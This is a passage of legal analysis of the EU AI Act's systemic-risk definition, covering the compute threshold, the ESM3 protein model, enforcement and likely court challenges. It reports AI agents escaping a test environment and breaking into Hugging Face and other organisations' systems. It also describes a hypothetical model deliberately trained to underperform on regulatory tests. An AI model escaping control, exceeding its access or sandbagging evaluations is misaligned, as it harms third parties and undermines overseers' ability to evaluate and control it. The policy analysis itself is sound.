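She also describes a paradox about compliance. Principles are meant to leave firms free to find better methods, but firms that do not know what the regulator will accept may choose conservative ones. AI safety badly needs better methods, yet a provider might keep using a test because the AI Office has seen it before, even if its researchers have found a better one.

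Black favours a tiered system, in which detailed rules support the principles in some areas and the principles cover conduct that the rules do not. Many critics of the AI Act want roughly the same. Black does not conclude that regulators should return to detailed rules, and the FSA's rulebook still ran to several thousand pages.

### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this debate to the most advanced AI systems. They recommend that governments begin with high-level principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce risks "to an acceptable level", while regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply. They also recommend that governments build expertise quickly and make the requirements more specific as good practices emerge.

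They choose between rules and principles for each requirement rather than for a law as a whole, based on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, and how important legal certainty is. They then choose whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should add the detail, based on each body's expertise and incentives and how easily it can update the text. On this approach, a government could already specify which information developers must report about their models, but should keep limits on training data abstract.

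The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which the table compares with the position under the AI Act in late 2026.

| Assumption of Schuett and colleagues | Does it hold for the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Less so for the four risks named in the Code than for the rest |
| Many safety practices are new | Largely, though the Code now describes a common process |
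| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Probably, because they have the models and many of the researchers |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Yes, which is why the AI Office must check their choices |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Less than in 2024, since the AI Office can now demand information |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than write detailed rules | Plausible for test methods, doubtful for contested values |
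| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Financially yes, at least for the largest |

The assumption about judging practices is plausible for technical work, because an expert can often see that a test was careless without being able to write the ideal test. But if a company considers a three-point gap in shortlisting rates acceptable, the AI Office has no good reason to reject that judgement unless it has some idea of what gap would be acceptable, which it could publish.

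Schuett and colleagues point out that the leading developers have millions of customers and are worth billions. That wealth helps them cope with legal uncertainty, because they can afford lawyers and survive a fine, but it does not help them foresee a decision that nobody could have foreseen. Under EU law, the test is whether a company could have known that its conduct was an offence, so its ability to pay does not justify an unforeseeable fine.

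Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if legal certainty were a key policy objective, but they did not think it was one at the time. They treat certainty as a goal that a government can trade against others. EU law also requires a minimum level of certainty, at least where a fine is possible. Schuett and colleagues say their framework is not written for any particular jurisdiction. It supports using an open standard that meets the EU minimum, but it can't show that a given standard does so.

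They also expected requirements to become more specific over time. Under the AI Act, the Commission can readily use binding acts to specify which models the rules cover, but not to specify the list of systemic risks. The legislature followed their first step but made later specification difficult where the duty is most open.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act's one important bright line, the presumption that applies above 10^25 training operations, shows what a rule does in this field. Developers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

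operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, as many do, only the active ones are counted.

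Take three models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

| Parameters in use | Estimated operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 120 billion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |

With this amount of data, the threshold is at about 111 billion parameters. The models with 100 and 120 billion parameters are probably very similar in what they can do, but the Act presumes high-impact capabilities only for the larger one. A company could also stay below the threshold on purpose by training the 100-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, instead of 17 trillion, which takes 1.02 × 10^25.

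Any bright line treats some nearly identical cases differently, which can look arbitrary. With a limit of 70 miles per hour, a driver at 71 is speeding but is hardly more dangerous than one at 69. But a bright line also lets a developer calculate, before training starts, whether its model will cross it.

Under the Commission guidelines of July 2025, providers must count the computing power that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data (data that another model generates). If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used another 1.2 × 10^24 operations for this work, the model's total would rise to 1.02 × 10^25. Providers may calculate the total with the formula or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The guidelines allow an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per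 cent.

The margin leaves a little doubt about which models cross the threshold. A developer could in good faith report 9.0 × 10^24 when the true total is as high as about 1.17 × 10^25. But this doubt affects only models near the threshold, and everyone knows what to measure, whereas a provider deciding whether an effect on society is "significant" has no such quantity to estimate.

A company that modifies someone else's model can calculate the guidelines' one-third limit in the same way. For the 120-billion-parameter model, the limit is 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations, which is substantial for an ordinary business, is less than 0.3 per cent of that. Most of the firms that told Hacker, Kilian and Costas they were worried about fine-tuning therefore have little reason to worry.

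The one-third limit has an odd result for very large models. If the original model took 10^26 operations to train, a company could use 3 × 10^25 to modify it and stay below the limit, although a new model trained with that much computation would be well above the threshold. If the Commission treated such a company as a provider despite the limit, the company would lose some of the certainty the guidelines were meant to give.

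### Leaving and joining the class

The legislature combined the threshold, which is a precise rule, with open standards for models on either side of it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified as posing systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model that is below the threshold.

A provider's chance of getting its model out of the systemic-risk category depends heavily on the argument it chooses. Suppose the provider of the 120-billion-parameter model used poor data, and the model performs no better than one from several years earlier. The provider can submit benchmark results to show that the model is far less capable than the most advanced ones. This is a factual argument that experts can check.

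Suppose instead that the model is very capable but the provider has excellent safeguards. To show that the model presents no systemic risks, the provider has to know what all the systemic risks are, which depends on the definition in Article 3(65). The uncertain definition therefore also affects whether a model is covered, though only for providers that make this argument.

The Commission designates models by applying the criteria in Annex XIII. Besides computation and business users, these include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the model's inputs and outputs, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of end-users. The annex does not weight them or specify how many a model has to meet, so a provider whose model is below the threshold cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate it.

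An open standard for designating models with systemic risk is much easier to accept because the Commission has to apply it first and tell the provider the result. The provider therefore learns that its model is in the class before the Commission can fine it for neglecting the extra duties. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. The duty to assess systemic risks involves no prior decision by the Commission, so the provider has to apply that standard itself and may discover its mistake only during an investigation.

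### ESM3, a model that the rule misses

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its structure or a description of its function, and the model predicts the rest. It could help develop vaccines and treatments, but some researchers fear it could also help people make biological weapons.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. It describes these judgements as subjective and cites other researchers who consider such tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk. Still, the Act's examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to developing biological weapons.

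The Act nevertheless seems not to cover ESM3, because a model with systemic risk must first be a general-purpose AI model. Such a model must have "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 does many different things, but all of them involve proteins, and it is unclear whether a range of tasks within one science is wide enough.

Recital 98 suggests that the protein model ESM3 could be a general-purpose AI model. The recital treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts of the data). The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The Commission guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Their indicative criterion is training computation above 10^23 operations together with the ability to generate language,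 or to turn text into images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of weather patterns or physical systems as examples of models that are not covered.

Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version easily exceeds 10^23 operations, but this is probably a mistake. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The formula yields only about 6.5 × 10^21 for one pass through that data, so the developer would have had to repeat the data about 165 times. The figure fits the largest version far better, since with 98 billion parameters it would need only two to three passes. If the figure belongs to that version, the smallest one fails both parts of the Commission's criterion. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the larger ones are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests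 for safety.

None of the versions of ESM3 comes near 10^25 operations, so the model would be classified as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. Annex XIII gives some support for designation because it mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, contrary to its own guidelines.

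Qureshi and colleagues discuss four remedies:

- the Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3;
- it could revise the guidelines, for instance by dropping the language requirement;
- the legislature could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model that is not general-purpose;
- the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with civilian and military uses.

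They consider designation the easiest option in the short term but would prefer to combine it with revised guidelines. That combination is also better for legal certainty. If the Commission designated ESM3 without revising the guidelines, developers of other biological models would no longer know whether they could rely on them.

ESM3 illustrates a drawback of precise criteria. Its developer can be fairly confident that the rules don't apply to it, but only because the criterion excludes a model that may be dangerous. A vaguer criterion might have covered ESM3, but it would also have made it unclear whether the rules applied to many harmless scientific models.

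### Is the threshold already out of date?

As developers use more computing power, more models cross the computing threshold that was meant to identify the most advanced. Meanwhile, other models become more capable without crossing it. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points to distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one), fine-tuning and specialised smaller models. It warns that computation may quickly become a poor proxy for risk and recommends that the AI Office reconsider the role computation plays. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the technical point does not depend on their support.

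The EU's amending law of July 2026 left the threshold at 10^25. That year, Hacker and colleagues described the threshold as already under scrutiny for revision, and also cited advances in reinforcement learning and more efficient use of computing power.

Defenders of an open standard can point out that the legislature set one numerical threshold for the most advanced models, and experts were asking to replace it before the Commission could enforce it. A fixed list of risks or a numerical limit on each might have become outdated just as quickly.

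The threshold has become a less accurate guide to danger, but it is still clear, because a developer can calculate which side of it a model is on. The legislature foresaw the loss of accuracy and gave the Commission the power to update the number. The threshold's history supports a regularly revised rule at least as well as it supports having no rule.

### What a changing technology can excuse

In *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (2025), Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund examine the tension between keeping a law stable and letting it adapt. This tension is real for some of the doubts about Article 3(65) but hardly exists for others.

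The pace of technological change does not justify the ambiguity of "specific to". The phrase has three possible meanings, and the legislature could have chosen one in 2024 without knowing anything about the models of 2026. On the level reading, a risk counts if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models. This reading would have adapted to new technology just as well if the Act had stated it explicitly. The legislature could also have settled whether "the Union market" includes fundamental rights, since the answer does not depend on how the technology changes.

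Changing technology also does not justify leaving open whether a provider must deal with bias, disinformation or environmental damage. People disagreed about these harms long before anyone built a large language model. The legislature may have had political reasons to avoid the question, but more knowledge of the technology would not have answered it.

The argument from change is much stronger for dangers nobody has thought of yet. A closed list written in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, would probably have omitted some abilities that worry people now. The argument is also strong for numerical limits and test methods, since a test that is hard for one generation of models may be easy for the next. In Intertanko, the Court accepted general wording for the similar reason that no legislature could describe every situation in advance.

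Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks but does not say to what level. A numerical limit for each risk would have been premature, but the legislature could have described the level in words, as it did for high-risk AI systems. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from those systems be "judged to be acceptable". That phrase is also vague, but it makes clear that a company does not have to eliminate the risk.

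The critics are right that technological change is a better reason to update the law than to leave gaps in it, but only for part of the definition. Even if the legislature had removed the avoidable ambiguities and left the rest open, a provider would still have had to judge for itself whether an unfamiliar risk was significant.

### Designs between a rule and a standard

In a 2018 paper for the UK government, Decker found that regulators rarely use only rules or only principles. They often add non-binding guidelines and safe harbours to broad goals, or add exceptions to precise rules. He also found little systematic evidence on how the approaches compare in practice, so any ranking of designs for the AI Act involves some guesswork.

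The legislature could put a list of systemic risks in an annex and let the Commission update it by delegated act. The Act already does this for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the Commission can amend that list under Article 7. It is therefore hard to argue that a list is impossible for AI.

The legislature would have to write the first list and the criteria for changing it, because it cannot delegate the essential elements of a law. Updating the list would also take time, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. If the Commission needed six months to draft the change, a new risk would stay off the list for at least nine months, during which several new models might come out.

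The legislature could reduce this problem by keeping the open duty but allowing fines for neglecting a risk only if it is on the list. For other risks, the Commission could request specific measures and fine providers that ignored the request. Providers would probably pay less attention to unlisted risks, but they would no longer face a fine for failing to guess that a risk counted.

Under a safe harbour, a company that meets a stated condition counts as complying with the law. For example, the Commission might accept a model's biological risk if the model did not raise beginners' success rate on an agreed set of laboratory tasks by more than half. A company could still exceed that limit, but it would have to justify its decision.

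Developers can easily design their models around the condition. Schuett and colleagues warn that companies may game precise rules, citing Volkswagen's diesel cars, which did well in official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. An AI developer could likewise train its model to do badly on the agreed tasks while leaving related abilities intact. The regulator would have to keep some tasks secret, change them often, and make an exception so that companies that cheat do not benefit from the condition.

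**Binding advance rulings.** Under this design, a provider describes its model and asks the AI Office whether a particular risk counts as systemic, or whether its limit for that risk is acceptable. The answer binds the Office as long as the provider described the facts accurately. Similarly, under EU customs law, an importer can request a decision on how the authorities will classify its goods, and the decision normally binds the authorities for three years.

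Three years would be far too long for an AI model, but the small number of providers makes the idea practical. If ten providers each asked five questions a year about each of four models, the Office would have to answer 200 questions a year, compared with 20,000 if there were a thousand providers. Even 200 would be a heavy load for a small team of specialists, though many questions would overlap.

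The Office would need deadlines, or companies would wait for answers while their competitors released models. It would also have to publish its reasoning so that other companies could benefit, leaving out trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. Publication would also help if close contact with a few large companies made the Office too sympathetic to them, as it might. No ruling could bind the Court of Justice, but a company that relied on one would have a very good defence against a fine.

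Hacker and colleagues want the Act to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and to state separately which models its duties cover. Coverage could depend on criteria such as computing power, benchmark results, release date and company size. The legislature could then limit the burden on small companies without implying that their models pose no systemic risk.

The proposal would remove the ambiguity of "specific to" and the problem that an unchanged model can lose its status when better ones appear. But it would also widen the definition. Large-scale discrimination and false output could both count as systemic risks without any comparison between old and new models. Providers would be more certain that they had to assess these risks, and would have more work to do. They would still have to decide when an effect is significant, and the proposal does not set an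 acceptable level of risk.

The table compares these designs with simply rewriting the ambiguous phrases.

| Design | Main gain in certainty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the ambiguous phrases | One meaning for "specific to" and "the Union market" | An amendment, which leaves "significant" vague |
| List amended by delegated act | Which risks count | Delay before new risks join the list |
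| Safe harbour | How much is enough for one risk | Gaming, and constant updating |
| Binding advance ruling | Both, for the model in question | Staff, delay and the danger of capture |
| Separate definition and coverage | No comparison with less advanced models | More risks to assess |

Rewriting the ambiguous phrases is the easiest of these options and sacrifices almost no flexibility, so failing to do it is the hardest to defend. Advance rulings suit this field unusually well because there are few providers, their models differ, and the regulator already talks to them. Listing specific risks and imposing fines only for those would do most to clarify which risks count.

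All of the designs require a decision about how much risk is acceptable. A safe harbour has to specify a number, and a ruling has to give a reason for accepting one company's limit and rejecting another's. The AI Office will have to make such decisions anyway if it enforces Article 55. The alternatives mainly change whether a company learns about these decisions before or after it releases its model.

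## Would the definition survive a court challenge?

The AI Office has not yet announced a decision on how much risk is acceptable. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine against a model provider, and no EU court had ruled on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). We can therefore only predict whether the definition would survive a challenge.

### Enforcement so far

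On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler notes.

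The Office then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since.

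These questions concern security and control over models, where the Code is already fairly detailed. They don't help a provider decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

Agence Europe reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that about 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. That is little more than one for each company that received a request. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. With so few staff, the Office will probably pursue clear breaches first, so companies could wait years for a ruling on doubtful ones.

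Uuk describes an open letter calling for faster action. In it, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market.

### The July 2026 incident and testing before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident fits the definition of systemic risk unusually well, since loss of control and cyber offence are two of the four risks named in the Code. Whether the Act's duties applied is less clear, because OpenAI had not released at least one of the models.

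Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that The New York Times described the breach as falling into a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. This fairly describes Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market.

The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI was not running such a trial on Hugging Face, so the exception does not apply to the escaped model.

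Other passages suggest that the duties begin earlier:

- Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development.
- Under Article 52, a provider may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training.
- Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, because they could do so much harm.
- The Commission guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run.
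- The Code asks signatories to assess and mitigate risks throughout that life, including before release.

One way to reconcile these texts is to read the duties as taking effect when a provider releases a model, but also covering what it did beforehand. A company would then breach Article 55 if it released a model without having assessed it during development, but not if it never released the model. On this reading, OpenAI had no Article 55 duties for its unreleased model in July.

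On the alternative reading, the duties apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, and Article 2(8) protects only activities that stay inside the laboratory. This reading fits the early notification duty and the Act's purpose better. However, the Act's articles prevail over its recitals, and neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. A court deciding on a fine would probably hesitate to narrow an express exclusion on that basis.

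*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion would not apply to it, because OpenAI was not testing it before release. OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's usual safeguards for the test, but the guidelines treat a provider's later changes as part of the same model. The uncertainty about unreleased models therefore affects only part of the July case, though it would affect all of a case that involved only unreleased models.

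*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. OpenAI informed the AI Office in July. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not file a formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

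The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. A break-in after which another company loses some data and spends a week on repairs may not qualify. The Code is clearer, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A provider in doubt can also report with little effort, since act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that an initial report only has to contain what the provider knows at the time.

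The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, because a company cannot tell from "might" which internal uses count. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but anyone facing a fine is entitled to rely on the Act's wording.

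A fine for the July events themselves would face another obstacle, because Article 101 did not apply until 2 August 2026 and a penalty cannot cover conduct that ended before the law provided for it. The Commission could still act against failings that continued after that date, such as an inadequate safety framework that the company kept using.

In the July case, the risk was obvious, but it was doubtful whether the Act covered it. Usually, the Act clearly covers a large developer, and the doubt is about the risk. The incident is therefore good evidence that the Act is unclear about testing, but almost no evidence that its definition of systemic risk is unclear.

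### From an investigation to a fine

The procedure for imposing a fine is much more definite than the duty. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules for that procedure.

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and ask for changes before it formally opens proceedings. If it demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means and the deadline. This access can include everything the provider's own employees can see, and the Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests.

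A provider has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only contain evidence. At this stage the provider can see the Commission's file, except for the Commission's internal documents. Only the provider's outside lawyers and experts may see most confidential documents.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings suspend it. If a company stops neglecting a risk on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until March 2032 to fine it. A request sent in March 2031 would extend that deadline to March 2036.

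Preliminary findings tell a company exactly what the Commission thinks it did wrong, but they come too late to make the offence foreseeable.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds a prima facie infringement. For instance, it may stop a provider from releasing a model. Barry Scannell, the lawyer who criticised the Code's "two-tier system", told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. The power to order interim measures suggests he is mistaken, at least about urgent cases.

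### How a challenge could reach the Court

A company can no longer challenge the Act's definition directly before the Court of Justice, because the deadline passed in 2024. Even before then, it would have struggled to show that such a general law concerned it individually.

A challenge to the definition would most likely come through an action against a Commission decision. A provider has two months to ask the General Court to annul a fine, a designation or an interim measure. It generally cannot challenge preliminary findings, because they are only steps towards a decision.

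In the same action, the provider can plead that the rule behind the decision is unlawful. It must show a legal connection between the rule and the decision, which is easy if the Commission has fined it for breaching Article 55, because the duties in that article depend on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The connection is weaker for a designation, because the Commission designates models for their capabilities or impact. But if a provider argues that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk and the Commission rejects the argument, the definition is part of the decision.

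If the plea succeeds, the court does not apply the rule in that case. The rule formally stays in force, but the Commission could hardly keep fining other companies under it.

A challenge could also begin in a national court. A business customer might sue a provider for damages for neglecting a systemic risk, and the provider might reply that the duty is invalid. If the national court seriously doubted that the duty was valid, it would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. If the Court of Justice ruled the duty invalid, its ruling would in practice bind every court in the EU. Such a case could take a long time to arise, because only the Commission enforces these duties.

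The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so suing is a little risky for the company. But this power also lets judges compromise. They can hold that the law covered a risk and uphold the finding that the company broke the law, but cut a €600 million fine to a symbolic amount because the law was unclear. This option gives the Court less reason to declare the definition invalid.

A court challenge would be slow. Zalando challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act in 2023, and the General Court ruled in September 2025. If the Commission imposed its first fine for breaching Article 55 in mid-2027 and a challenge took as long, the judgment would come in 2029, before any appeal.

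### Three possible fines

The result would depend on what the company had done. The table gives a prediction for each of three fines, assuming that the Commission proves the facts and that the conduct took place after 2 August 2026.

| Reason for the fine | Predicted result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The provider ignored cyber offence, one of the Code's four risks | The fine stands | None |
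| The provider considered discrimination and wrongly excluded it | The duty stands, but the court cancels the fine or makes it symbolic | No fine in unclear cases |
| The provider's limit for biological risk was too lax | The fine stands only if no competent provider could have defended the limit | No fine in unclear cases, and poor drafting |

In a case about cyber offence, a provider that had not signed the Code could point out that the Code does not bind it, so the Commission must prove a breach of the Act itself. The provider could also argue that older models help attackers too, so the risk is not "specific to" the most advanced ones.

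The second argument depends on the category reading, which a court would probably reject. On the level reading, the Commission would have to show that the most advanced models help attackers markedly more than other models do, and Recital 110 specifically mentions offensive cyber capabilities. The Commission also said in a press release about cybersecurity that the Code "further specifies" the Act's requirements (European Commission, 2026). A company with expert lawyers could hardly argue that the fine was unforeseeable.

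Harmful manipulation would be a closer case. The recital mentions disinformation and harm to democratic processes, but the Commission would have to prove, as a matter of fact, that the best models manipulate people much better than their predecessors. A provider that had tested this and found no difference would have a respectable defence, but one that had never looked into it would not, because it had notice from the Code that the Commission might consider the risk systemic.

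**Discrimination.** Company A, from the earlier example, tested its recruitment model and decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk. Suppose the AI Office disagrees and the Commission fines the company.

The Commission would start with Recital 110, which lists harmful bias and discrimination, and with the definition's reference to fundamental rights. It could argue that the model's wide use makes the harm far greater than before. It could also point out that Article 55 requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks. On that basis, it could argue that a provider must at least assess any risk that might be systemic, and that doubt about the definition is a reason to do more work.

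The word "possible" helps the Commission much less against A, which considered discrimination, than against a company that never did. It cannot mean that a provider must fully analyse every risk that somebody might call systemic, because then the definition would no longer limit the duty. It may mean only that the harm has not happened yet.

A has several good arguments. On the level reading, its test results are evidence that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code, which the Commission had called adequate, left it to A to decide, and no earlier decision had rejected A's view. The consultancy in AC-Treuhand at least had an old Commission decision as a warning, and it knew that it was helping a cartel, whereas A was trying to comply.

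A could not rely on legal advice alone. In Schenker, a 2013 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company does not escape a fine merely because its lawyers told it that its conduct was lawful. But the company in Schenker had taken part in a price agreement, and the Court thought it must have been aware that its conduct restricted competition. A's mistake would instead be about whether the rule covered the risk at all.

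A court might well decide that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, since both the recital and the Act's purpose support this. That decision would bind A and its competitors from then on. A court is less likely to let the Commission punish A for failing to predict that decision. The case therefore supports the no-fine claim and, to some extent, the drafting claim, because the legislature could have settled the question in one sentence.

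The prediction is weaker for a company that gave discrimination no thought. Such a company would have failed to exercise diligence, and a court could uphold a moderate fine without deciding exactly which risks the definition covers.

**A limit that is too lax**

Suppose the company with the fivefold limit in the earlier laboratory example released its model, which tripled beginners' success rate, without further safeguards. The dispute would be about how far Article 55 required the company to mitigate a risk that everyone agrees is systemic.

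The company would argue that no published text contained a limit, that it had justified its choice, and that the AI Office had received the company's framework before the release and said nothing. The last point would help but not be decisive, because silence is not the "precise assurance" that creates a legitimate expectation.

The Commission would reply that many lawful duties do not specify the level of care required. The Court upheld "serious negligence" in Intertanko, and a developer of frontier models knows more about these tests than any judge. EU courts also tend to give the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments, as long as its evidence is sound and supports its conclusion. That discretion could help the Commission show that fivefold was too high, but not that the company could have known this, because the court would decide that legal question for itself.

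Some limits would be plainly unlawful even without an official number. If beginners succeed 10 per cent of the time without the model, a company that set its limit at a twelvefold increase would never have to add a safeguard, because the success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. A court would probably uphold a fine against that company, or against one that raised its limit after seeing a bad test result.

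However, competent people could disagree over whether the limit should be twofold or fivefold, and a court would probably cancel the fine. In such cases the Commission would be safer using Article 93 to request specific safeguards first, though the company could still contest the request.

### The plea that the definition is invalid

In any of these cases the company could also argue that Article 3(65) is too unclear to apply to anyone. Its best argument is that "systemic risk", unlike "serious negligence" in Intertanko, has no settled legal meaning and no definitions in national law. It could add that the legislature had no good reason to leave "specific to" ambiguous.

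The company would still have to show that the definition is unclear in most cases. If a court counted each harmful event as a case, the unclear cases would easily outnumber the clear ones, because bias and false output occur in everyday use, perhaps millions of times a day, while attempts to build a biological weapon are extremely rare.

To judge how unclear the definition is, a court would more sensibly count kinds of risk than individual harmful answers, because a provider decides once for each kind of risk, when it assesses a model, whether that risk is systemic. The definition clearly covers weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, and probably covers large accidents and the disruption of critical sectors. It is doubtful whether it covers discrimination, false output and several social harms. That leaves a lot of doubt, but not enough to make the provision impossible to apply.

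The Court could also take the easier option of adopting the level reading, giving some guidance on what makes an impact significant, and holding that the definition is clear enough on that reading. It did much the same with serious negligence. Article 3(65) would probably survive, with a narrower and clearer meaning than it has now.

Even if that prediction is wrong, providers might not be free of the duty immediately. The Court can keep the effects of an invalid law in place until the legislature replaces it, and it would have a strong reason to do so if providers of the most capable models would otherwise have no duty to assess the risk of biological attacks.
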